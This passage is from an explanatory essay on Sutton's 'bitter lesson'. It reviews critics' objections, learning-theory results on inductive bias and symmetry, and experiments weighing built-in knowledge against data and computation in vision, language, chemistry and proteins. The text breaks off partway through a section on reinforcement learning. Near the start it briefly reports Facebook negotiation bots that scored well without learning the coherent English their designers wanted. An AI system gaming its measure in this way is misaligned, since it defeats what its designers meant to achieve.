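Bailey herself objected to the contests. She argued that researchers chose chess because they believed a program could master it only by playing as people do, not because they wanted a chess-playing machine for its own sake. When a program won by other means, Sutton's side counted it as a victory, while the other side found that chess had been the wrong test.

Bailey compared this with an experiment at Facebook in which two bots negotiated over how to divide some items. The researchers wanted the bots to learn to communicate in coherent English, but the score did not depend on it, so the bots learned to score well without it. She suspected that any test precise enough to measure progress in AI can be passed without anything that people would recognise as intelligence.

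Her suspicion is worth taking seriously because a search program has to score its candidates automatically and a learning program needs a measure of its errors or success. A well-defined benchmark meets both needs, so a record made up of such benchmarks favours search and learning from the start. Vague goals, such as understanding a book, are harder for these methods to pursue and harder to include in a history like Sutton's.

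But Bailey accepts that the measure and the goal coincide in speech recognition and computer vision, where people just want the words or objects identified, so her objection does not apply to two of Sutton's four cases. In the other two, it could be used to dismiss any success, because someone can always say afterward that the test never measured intelligence. The objection would be more convincing if researchers said in advance which result would change their minds.

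### How long is "ultimately"?

Nielsen was troubled by Sutton's claim that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and asked whether that meant 5 years, 20 or 100. Without a date, nobody can use the claim to predict whether domain knowledge, computation or a hybrid will work best over the next decade. Sutton hints at a timescale when he says that massively more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but his own examples often took longer. Pronunciation dictionaries, for example, remained part of leading speech systems for nearly forty years after the DARPA competition.

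A specialised method can also be worth having even if something better will replace it. People can use it in the meantime, and it may show what is possible on a narrow task years before a general method gets there. Practical applications bring in funding and produce data that general methods later learn from. Sutton does not account for these benefits when he calls such work "a colossal waste". He would reply that time spent on it is time not spent on methods that scale, which is true but does not show that the trade was bad.

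Nielsen also thought that Sutton had chosen his examples from too small a part of computing. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning, he wrote, and if that ever became routine, it would not be for decades. He answered the objection that these are not AI problems by saying that it defines AI as whatever is difficult to do with traditional methods, which guarantees Sutton's conclusion.

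Language models have complicated the operating-system example. They now write a great deal of ordinary program code, so they can help produce an operating system, although the computer still runs conventional code rather than a neural network. The calculator example is stronger because people already know the exact rules of arithmetic, so a program doesn't need to discover them by learning.

Nielsen's other counter-example is integer factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. He says that algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to it than Moore's law. A computer that tries divisors one at a time may need about 10⁵⁰ divisions to factor a 100-digit number, which would take about 10⁴¹ seconds at a billion divisions a second. Doing it in a day would require a machine about 10³⁶ times as fast. That is about 120 doublings in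 speed, or 240 years at one doubling every two years. Modern algorithms can factor numbers of this size in less than a day on a desktop computer.

This is strong evidence that cheaper computation does not explain all progress in computing. It is weaker evidence against general methods, because the better algorithms work on any large number and run faster on faster machines.

Nielsen agreed that when people would enjoy understanding a problem, they wrongly assume that understanding it is how they should solve it, which is close to Sutton's psychological claim. He recommended treating the lesson as a useful rule of thumb and checking whether it holds in each case.

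### Marcus and open-ended problems

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) objected that the tasks in Sutton's history, such as games, object classification and speech recognition, are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. A Go program always faces the same rules and the same definition of winning, while the engineers who had to repair the air supply on the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft faced a problem that nobody had practised.

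Marcus took his evidence from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2019. When a prompt said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, GPT-2's output was that they were "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, its total was seventeen. Marcus called this "pointillistic" intelligence, meaning that it works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. He thought that more data and computation would not fix this, that AI needed human knowledge and explicit internal models of the world, and that systems without such models would "forever resemble GPT-2".

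That forecast was wrong about the examples. Later language models, trained on far more text with far more computation, routinely answer questions like these. Marcus may still be right that a reliable system needs an internal model of the world, because a network could learn one from data. But then people would not have to build it in, which is what he and Sutton disagree about.

Marcus also had a more technical argument, based on a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. If every training example is an even number, such as 1010 or 0100, the last digit is always 0. The network then copies new even numbers correctly but turns 0011 into 0010. The standard training procedure changes each connection in proportion to its input:

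change in weight = −(learning rate) × (error signal) × (input)

The last input is always 0 in training, so the weights attached to it never change and the network never learns what to do with a 1 in that position. Training on any number of additional even numbers would not help. A designer could fix this by making the network treat every digit alike, which is the assumption behind convolution. Adding odd numbers to the training data would also work, but only if someone notices that they are missing.

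The unevenness that Marcus described has not disappeared either. The AI models in *ArchitectureIQ* beat human experts overall, but they often kept the same prediction when a change of dataset should have reversed it. Neither a few worked examples nor more computation before answering improved their results.

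## What learning theory says about built-in assumptions

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" According to Clark, in issue 143 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, Welling argued that designers need to impose few assumptions of their own when they have enough data, but must otherwise use human knowledge "to fill the gaps".

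Sutton had conceded that human knowledge is valuable when computation is fixed. Welling argued that data can be the fixed quantity instead, and that a faster computer does not automatically produce more of it. In Go it does, because AlphaZero had a perfect copy of the rules and could generate as many games as its chips could play. Welling's counter-example was the self-driving car. Serious accidents are rare, and developers can't stage them on public roads to collect data. He thought computation could not solve most of the problems in self-driving, and that designers would have to build in stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics.

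Welling also thought that generative models could help a system cope with situations its data do not cover. In an earlier article, he explained that a generative model describes the process that produces the data, while a discriminative model goes directly from measurements to labels. He expected artificial general intelligence to require model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program uses a model of its surroundings to predict what its actions will do. A program with a good model can use computation to practice, as AlphaZero did with the rules of Go. This view conflicts with Sutton's only if people have to design the model, because a program can also learn one from experience.

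Sometimes there is no time to wait for data. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act quickly on sparse and unreliable figures and relied mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread. Pearl adds that a model helps people decide which data to collect.

### Bias and variance

Welling based his argument on the *bias-variance trade-off*, which he called the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. Downey (2026), in *Inductive Bias*, a set of university course slides, presents the standard decomposition of a model's expected squared error. If *y* is the true answer and *f̂*(*x*) is the prediction for input *x*, then, averaging over the training sets the model might have received,

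E[(*y* − *f̂*(*x*))²] = bias² + variance + noise

*Bias* here means statistical bias, the gap between the model's average prediction and the correct one. It is different from inductive bias, which refers to the assumptions built into a model. *Variance* is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. *Noise* is randomness in the answers that no model can predict. A correct assumption reduces variance without adding statistical bias.

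Suppose a delivery company wants to estimate the average time for a route, and trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The average of *n* recorded trips has no bias and a variance of 100/*n*. An expert's guess that is 2 minutes too high has no variance and a squared bias of 4. The guess is better with fewer than 25 trips, and the recorded average is better with more. If the guess were exactly right, the recorded average would never be better, however many trips the company recorded.

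The company could also combine the two by counting the guess as 25 extra trips. Its expected squared error, leaving out noise, would then be 100/(*n* + 25), which is lower than the recorded average's error at every *n*, although at a million trips the extra 25 hardly matter. The expert's guess works exactly like 25 extra trips of data here. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's designers, as saying that most methods stop adding value at scale because they are "extra training data in disguise".

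Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University recommends assumptions that favour some solutions without ruling out the others. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, he calls them soft inductive biases. He also questions the textbook inference that more flexible models must have higher variance. As neural networks grow, their error on new data can rise and then fall again, a pattern called *double descent*. The bias-variance decomposition still holds, but it doesn't follow that a designer with little data needs a small model.

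### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorem* is the usual argument that learning from data alone is impossible. David Wolpert published the best-known version in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short one. Take a finite set of possible inputs and a finite set *Y* of labels, and suppose that every way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely. Then for any learning algorithm, and any training set that leaves out some inputs, the expected share of errors on the remaining inputs is

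(|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|

where |*Y*| is the number of labels. With two labels, this is one half, the same as flipping a coin.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the result with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learner has tasted six and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible cases, and whatever the learner predicts, it gets both bowls right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the remaining case. If the four cases are equally likely, its average error is one half, so having tasted the first six doesn't help it predict the other two.

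The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all labelings are equally likely, which already makes learning impossible. Lattimore and Hutter point out that a thousand years of blue skies would then give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. People often cite the theorem as proof that designers must tailor algorithms to each domain, but that argument depends on this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker conclusion that does not need it. They argue that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another does well, and therefore needs an inductive bias.

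Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that a preference for simplicity works across many domains, so people don't necessarily have to supply a separate bias for each task. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in a thousand random strings of ones and zeros has a program at least 11 digits shorter than the string itself, while real datasets usually compress well. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Even untrained language models with random parameters were more likely to generate simple number sequences. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, learned useful patterns from tables of airline delays that the researchers had rearranged into pictures. This shows that part of the networks'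 bias isn't specific to images, though not that they are as accurate as methods designed for tables.

Data can also help to choose between more specific assumptions. In *cross-validation*, a program trains several models, tests them on examples it has held back and keeps the best. A standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use shows how little the choice costs. If a program tests *k* models on *n* held-back examples, then with 95% confidence the chosen model's true error rate exceeds its measured one by at most

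√((ln *k* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 examples, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points for a single model, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. A program can therefore search through many candidate assumptions without being badly misled by chance, which supports Sutton's advice to build in methods of discovery. But it still needs candidates to test and enough computation to train them all.

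A preference for simplicity can also mislead. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the correct label for a four-digit binary number is its first digit. If all the training examples start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", which is wrong for every number that starts with 1. Marcus's copying network, which was trained only on even numbers, failed in much the same way. Choosing the examples at random would probably have prevented the error.

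### What a correct symmetry is worth

Theorists can calculate the value of some assumptions exactly, and symmetry is the best-studied case. A task is *invariant* under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the correct output unchanged, as when a rotated photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat". It is *equivariant* if the output transforms in the matching way, as when rotating a molecule also rotates the forces on its atoms. Mathematicians call a complete set of such transformations a *group*. The group for a Go board has eight transformations, which are the four rotations, each with or without a reflection.

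Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much an invariance reduces the number of examples needed. They studied kernel ridge regression, a method that makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. They assumed that the true function is smooth and exactly invariant, and that the inputs come from a smooth space of limited size. The method's expected error, beyond what noise makes unavoidable, is then proportional to

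(σ²*V* / *n*)^(*s*/(*s* + *d*/2))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of examples and *s* measures how smooth the function is. *V* and *d* are the volume and dimension of the input space when inputs related by the symmetry are treated as one. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can guarantee a lower error on such functions, except by a constant factor.

Building in a finite group of symmetries divides *V* by the number of transformations in the group and leaves *d* unchanged. Building in the eight symmetries of a Go board therefore has the same effect as using eight times as many examples. A continuous group, such as all rotations about an axis, can also reduce *d*, which makes the error fall faster as data accumulate. For example, if a quantity varies over the surface of a globe and *s* = 2, an ordinary learner has *d* = 2 and needs 32 times as many examples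 to reduce its error tenfold. If the quantity depends only on latitude and this is built in, *d* falls to 1 and the learner needs only 18 times as many.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves that the gain from building in a finite group of symmetries approaches the size of the group as the data grow, and is smaller before that. But some groups are enormous. Ten interchangeable objects can appear in about 3.6 million orders. In lattice field theory, the physics example from the replies to Sutton, symmetries act separately at each point of a grid, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of points. That may explain why Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, suspected that learning without these symmetries takes exponentially more data and computation.

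These theorems cover kernel methods, which neural networks resemble only under certain conditions. The exact factors may not carry over to a large network.

### What a wrong symmetry costs

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) uses handwritten digits to distinguish three kinds of built-in assumption. A network that gives the same answer when a digit is turned upside down assumes that the turn doesn't change which digit it is. This is correct for 0, which still looks like 0, and incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. For 4 the assumption is *extrinsic*, because upside-down 4s do not occur in the data.

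A network with an incorrect symmetry has a maximum accuracy that more data cannot raise. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) gives the formula. For each set of inputs that the network must treat alike, find the share with the most common label, then average these shares over all inputs. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and every upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9. The network can get at most half of the 6s and 9s right, so its maximum accuracy is

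0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%

A sufficiently flexible network without the symmetry has no such limit. When a network with the symmetry predicts numbers instead of labels, its lowest possible error depends on how much the correct answers vary among the inputs it must treat alike.

### Shifts, slopes and floors

A learner's error often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples *n*:

error = floor + *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

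An assumption can change any of the three constants. Take four invented learners, with errors in percentage points:

- The unconstrained learner has an error of 100/√*n*.
- A correct assumption halves the constant *a*, giving 50/√*n*.
- A slightly wrong assumption gives the same help but adds a floor of 0.5, giving 50/√*n* + 0.5.
- Another correct assumption makes the curve steeper, giving 100/*n*^0.6.

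| Examples | Unconstrained | Correct, lower constant | Slightly wrong | Correct, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.025 |

The unconstrained learner draws level with the slightly wrong one when

100/√*n* = 50/√*n* + 0.5, or *n* = 10,000

The learner with the higher constant never catches up with the one that has the correct assumption, because 100/√*n* is always twice 50/√*n*. At 100 examples the two learners with lower constants are hard to tell apart, so a researcher with a small dataset could easily mistake the wrong assumption for a correct one.

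The crossing point is very sensitive to the size of the floor. If the floor were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the unconstrained learner would need a hundred times as many examples to catch up, or a million. If the curve were flatter, with error falling with the fourth root of *n*, a tenfold smaller floor would multiply the number of examples needed by 10,000. A slightly wrong assumption can therefore remain useful for a researcher's whole career, even though the unconstrained learner would eventually do better.

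The lower constant is worth four times as much data at every size, but the advantage in accuracy shrinks from 5 points to 0.05. Whether it still justifies an expert's time depends on how hard it is to get more data. A hospital studying a rare disease may be unable to find four times as many patients, while a company collecting web pages may easily get four times as many. The steeper slope is worth more data as scale increases, from 4.6 times as much at an error of 1 point to ten times as much at 0.1.

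On the error curve, Sutton's plateau corresponds to a floor, and his claim that human knowledge makes methods less able to use computation corresponds to a flatter slope. Both can happen, but not simply because an assumption comes from human knowledge. A correct symmetry, for example, lowers the constant or makes the slope steeper. Go's eight symmetries form a finite group, so the theory predicts that building them in only lowers the constant. This fits AlphaZero's success without them.

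### Where the theory stops

These results assume that someone knows whether the symmetry is correct, as physicists often do. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), on models that predict the forces between atoms, reports the view that symmetries, conservation laws and locality are truths about the physical world. Locality is less certain than the others because electric forces act over long distances, so a model that ignores distant atoms may never get its error below a certain level. According to the paper, how data, model size and built-in assumptions interact is an open question even in this field.

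For open-ended tasks, such as writing a useful report or running a household, nobody can write down the correct function or list the transformations that leave it unchanged. Designers therefore can't use the theory to determine which assumptions are correct, or how much error a wrong one would leave even with unlimited data. For example, recurrent networks' preference for nearby words looked reasonable until transformers did better without it.

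The theorems also concern the number of examples needed, while Sutton's argument is about computation. A built-in symmetry may reduce that number but increase the computation each example takes. In a later podcast interview, Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, Welling said that training on rotated copies of the data sometimes works better than building in the symmetry, because constraints on a network can make good solutions harder to find. He still described the choice as a trade-off between data and inductive bias, and warned that an imperfect bias limits how good the results can get. But he accepted that "there is a bitter lesson", and advised designers to make sure their architectures scale unless the dataset is tiny.

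## Experiments that remove built-in knowledge and add data and compute

Experiments can measure how much data and computation a built-in assumption saves. Researchers train two networks that differ in how much knowledge people have built in, give both more data or computation, and see whether the gap in performance closes. This is the fairest available test of Sutton's advice, but only if both networks are good examples of their kind. Several well-known results have depended on how good the compared networks were.

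### Image recognition without convolution

The Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest did not enter a comparable network without convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced one, the *Vision Transformer*. It cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and processes them as a language model processes words. Self-attention lets each patch use information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn this from the photographs. But it applies the same weights to every patch, so it keeps a little of what convolution assumes.

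Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the Vision Transformer with ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. They trained both on random subsets of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled photographs. With 9 million photographs, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed about the same computation. With 90 million or more, it did better. When both kinds of network were trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet instead, the ResNets did better.

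With the full collection, Vision Transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. The largest reached 88.55% on ImageNet after the equivalent of 2,500 days on one core of a Google AI chip, while a very large ResNet reached 87.54% after 9,900 days. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their network also learned some of the knowledge they had not built in. Its internal codes for the patches came to reflect rows and columns, and parts of its early layers attended only to nearby patches, much as convolution does.

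This resembles the pattern in Sutton's history, with built-in knowledge ahead at first and a more general network overtaking it. But the comparison was between a new general design and an old specialised one, as the ResNet design dated from 2016 and researchers had improved convolutional networks since then.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested NFNets, a newer family of convolutional networks published at about the same time as the Vision Transformer. Three of the four researchers had helped develop NFNets. They left the design unchanged and trained networks on about 4 billion labelled photographs, using from 400 to 110,000 core hours each on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They compared the networks' accuracy on ImageNet with published results for Vision Transformers trained on a 3-billion-image version of the same collection.

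| Network | Convolutional? | ImageNet accuracy | Training, in TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Yes | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | No | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | No | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | No | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The training figures for the transformers are estimates, and the NFNets had the advantage of a design optimised for this particular chip. Even so, the match is close enough that the 2020 result no longer shows that convolution holds a network back, though it still shows that a network can do without convolution if it has enough data. A better convolutional network kept up with the transformers at budgets far beyond the point where the ResNets had fallen behind. If convolution were a harmful assumption, it should have hurt the NFNets more as the budget grew.

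Smith and colleagues wrote that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and compute mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. This differs from Sutton's advice to build in as little as possible. If the two designs perform equally well, there is no reason to remove convolution from a network that already has it.

In other comparisons, convolution also did no harm at scale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that a modernised convolutional network matched or outperformed Swin Transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset. However, Swin Transformers also have image-specific features, so both designs were specialised. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention that matched ViT-G/14 with about two-thirds of the computation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that the advantage of their own hybrids disappeared in larger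 models, so the value of convolution seems to depend on how designers combine it with attention.

Convolution may have stopped mattering partly because it guarantees less symmetry than people assume. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how far a network's output departs from the symmetry it is supposed to have. Even networks designed to be equivariant violate the symmetry, mainly because they sample fine detail too coarsely. Model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect equivariance more than the architecture does. A large Vision Transformer may therefore learn symmetries similar to those a large convolutional network has by design.

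Convolution is still useful when photographs are scarce. One chapter of *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* describes compact transformers for small datasets, which process the image with convolution before applying attention. The dissertation also gives QR codes as an example where the assumption behind convolution fails. Neighbouring squares in a QR code do little to predict each other, so a preference for local patterns doesn't help.

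### Rankings that change with scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) found large differences between architectures in language processing, which suggests that the NFNet result does not extend to every reasonable architecture. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English web text and for the same number of steps. They then trained the models further and tested them on 17 language tasks.

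The ordinary transformer improved most steadily with scale, although it was not the best at every size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a small Evolved Transformer, which combines attention with convolution, scored 66.2, while a small ordinary transformer scored 65.3. At the largest size, the Evolved Transformer scored 78.3 and the ordinary transformer 81.5. A purely convolutional design improved only from 63.6 with 210 million parameters to 64.1 with 2.3 billion, while the ordinary transformer improved from 74.0 to 81.5 over a similar range. Tay and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the tasks require comparing one passage with another, which convolutions are poorly equipped to do.

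This is the clearest case in these experiments of an assumption flattening the curve, as Sutton says human knowledge tends to. But it also complicates his advice, because the Evolved Transformer's design was found by automated search, one of the two methods he recommends, and still scaled worse than one designed by hand. A design should be judged by whether it keeps improving with scale, regardless of how it was produced. Testing it at a single size cannot show this, just as Banko and Brill could not have found the best algorithm for a billion words by testing on a million.

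The experiment gave every model the same number of training steps, which may suit some designs better than others. Tay and colleagues also warn that they scaled up their largest Switch Transformer badly.

### Saving data and saving computation

Physics allows cleaner tests than images or language, which have only approximate symmetries, because researchers know exactly which transformations leave physical laws unchanged. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator to produce 400,000 short scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. Each network took two successive moments as input and predicted the next. If the whole scene is rotated, reflected or moved, the prediction should change in the same way. The paper compared a transformer with this symmetry built in to an otherwise similar one without it.

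In one series of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues held computation fixed and varied the amount of data. With little data, the equivariant network performed far better than the ordinary transformer. The gap closed when they trained the transformer on randomly rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the scenes, a technique called *data augmentation*, for thousands of passes through the data. This training could therefore replace the built-in symmetry as a way to learn from limited data.

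In the other series, they made data practically unlimited and varied computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Augmentation made no difference here, because the network never saw the same scene twice. The equivariant network's error was still about half the other's at every budget. The fitted curves for computation *C* were

ordinary: 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / *C*^0.236

At the ordinary transformer's rate of improvement, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation. If a fixed budget buys twice as much computation every two years, the ordinary transformer would need more than seven years to match the gain from the built-in symmetry.

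The ordinary transformer has the slightly larger exponent, so if the curves continued unchanged, it would catch up at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. This forecast is unreliable because the margins of error on the two exponents overlap, and the curves may be parallel. If they are, the built-in symmetry lowers the constant without changing the exponent, and the ordinary transformer would never catch up.

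However, Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and real machines ran the equivariant network less efficiently. They found that two models with the same nominal count could differ up to tenfold in training time. This could cancel most of the thirteenfold saving until engineers write better software for equivariant networks. Sutton's side has a good argument, since general designs attract the most engineering effort and hardware makers optimise for them.

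Even the "ordinary" transformer had a lot of built-in knowledge. Half of its attention heads attended only within a single object, and its output stage kept every object rigid. The researchers added the rigidity rule to both networks because it substantially improved early results. The experiment therefore measures the value of one symmetry in networks that already contain other physical knowledge, and provides little evidence about a network with none.

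### Two opposite results on molecules

Predicting the forces between atoms is a more practical test. Chemists can calculate these forces from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate them. In October 2025 two groups published large experiments whose results seem to conflict.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms but represent geometry differently. One has no rotational symmetry built in, and the others encode it in increasing detail. The error fell as a power of computation for all four. The last column of the table below, calculated from the exponents, gives the extra computation needed to halve the error.

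| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.14 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Directions | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric shapes | 0.40 | 5.6 times |

If these curves hold, the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's essay. Measuring training time in hours instead of FLOP gave the same ordering, so inefficient software does not explain it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the symmetry to the unconstrained network. Training on rotated copies stopped it from memorising a small dataset but left the exponent at 0.14. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not change the exponent either, and training then took six times as much compute.

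A continuous symmetry can steepen the curve by reducing the number of dimensions, but the size of the effect is puzzling because rotations remove only three of the roughly 3*n* dimensions of a molecule with *n* atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say that the change in slope needs a new explanation. Other differences between the networks, such as how many atoms they include in a calculation at once, may explain part of it. But adding geometric detail within eSEN also steepened the curve, which is harder to explain that way.

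In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave an unmodified transformer only each atom's type and coordinates and the molecule's charge and spin. They did not build in which atoms were neighbours or what happens when a molecule rotates. A billion-parameter version had accuracy competitive with eSEN, the most successful design in the other study, when both had the same training data and computation.

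The transformer had also learned some of the physics. In its early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of the distance, as electric forces do. Attention dropped off between 6 and 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about where designers of specialised networks set a fixed cut-off by hand. In later layers the range varied and was wider for isolated atoms, which a fixed cut-off does not allow.

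To check that this was not a coincidence, Kreiman and colleagues created three artificial worlds in which energy falls with the first, second or fourth power of distance. Attention followed each world's law, and came closer to the correct exponent as data and model size increased. This is good evidence for Sutton's view that designers can leave such facts for the system to discover.

Both results can be correct because the experiments used different unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers, which they found unstable on this task, and their unconstrained network got worse when they added layers. Its shallow slope may be due more to that design than to the absence of symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues used a stronger general network with a special two-stage training procedure, but they compared it directly with eSEN at only one budget, so the comparison does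 not show which would be ahead with ten times the computation. The general network may have been the weak competitor in chemistry, as the specialised network was in vision in 2020.

Two further studies from 2025 favour some built-in knowledge, but with less evidence. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compares an equivariant network with a transformer on 100,000 samples of materials data. The fitted exponents for model size were 0.383 for the equivariant network and 0.120 for the transformer, so halving the error would take about six times as many parameters for the first and over 300 times as many for the second. These parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because equivariant networks usually do more calculation per parameter (about ten times as much in the rigid-body experiment). The dataset is also small enough that one would expect built-in knowledge to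 help.

*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a compromise in which the designers leave the transformer's structure alone but reward it during training for representing rotated molecules consistently. On up to 4 million molecules, this worked better than training on rotated copies alone. With rotated copies alone, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones. People still supply the knowledge that rotation matters, but they do so through the training objective, so the finished network runs as an ordinary transformer.

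### Proteins, and symmetries too large to learn

AlphaFold 3 is a well-known case of a team removing scientific knowledge from a successful program. In AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's earlier program for predicting protein shapes, the structure stage gave each amino acid its own frame of reference, described side chains by their bond angles and used equivariant components. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this stage with a *diffusion model*, which starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the noise. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the team found no benefit in equivariant architectures and relied on data augmentation instead. According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the new stage dropped nearly everything people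 had credited for AlphaFold 2's success.

The change made the program more general. Frames and angles designed for amino acids cannot describe a drug molecule or a strand of DNA. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that working directly with atomic coordinates let AlphaFold 3 cover proteins, nucleic acids, ions and small molecules in one system. This supports Sutton's preference for methods that don't need rebuilding for each task.

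AlphaFold 3 is weaker evidence that the old knowledge had reduced accuracy on proteins, because the team changed the architecture, the training objective and the range of molecules together. It still compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, though it relies on this less than AlphaFold 2 did. That comparison uses biologists' knowledge that related proteins tend to keep the same shape.

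Lattice field theory is a harder case for Sutton's argument. AlphaFold's designers could replace a built-in symmetry with rotated copies of the training data because a molecule can turn in only three independent ways, so a moderate number of random rotations covers the possible orientations fairly well. A lattice has far too many symmetries for this. A grid with 16 points along each of four dimensions has 65,536 points. Even with only two possible transformations at each point, a single configuration would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ equivalent versions, and no amount of augmentation could cover a meaningful share of them.

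Kyle Cranmer, who doubted that ordinary deep learning could handle such problems, co-wrote a 2021 paper with Danilo Rezende and others on building such a symmetry into a program that samples field configurations. Brehmer and colleagues cite the paper as one of the successes of equivariance. The argument from numbers is strong for systems that learn the symmetry from examples, but it doesn't rule out that a future system could infer the rule itself from a few cases, as physicists did.

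A built-in symmetry can also help a system handle conditions it did not train on. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a learned method for drawing samples from complicated probability distributions. One version treats a distribution and an enlarged copy of it alike, while another has to learn about size from its training problems. The version with the symmetry did somewhat worse overall on the kind of problem it had trained on, but it generalised better to modified ones. The researchers suspect that the other version learned the typical size of its training problems, which helped only while the size stayed the same. A benchmark that resembled the training data would have understated the value of the built-in knowledge.

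### General fixes in reinforcement learning

The experiments so far concern knowledge of images, language or physics. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) asked a related question about learning algorithms in reinforcement learning, Sutton's field. They studied *actor-critic* methods, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network predicts how much reward those actions will bring. The actor tends to choose actions whose reward the critic overestimates, so the critic's errors grow. The usual remedy is to train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates.

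Nauman and colleagues compared three such remedies designed for reinforcement learning with techniques for training any neural network. *Layer normalisation*, for example, keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, and *resets* periodically return the network to its random starting state while keeping its recorded experience. They divided all nine techniques into three groups of three and tried every combination with at most one from each group, a total of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. They ran each design ten times on each of 14 simulated robot tasks, at each of two levels of computation per step of experience, which took almost 18,000 training runs.

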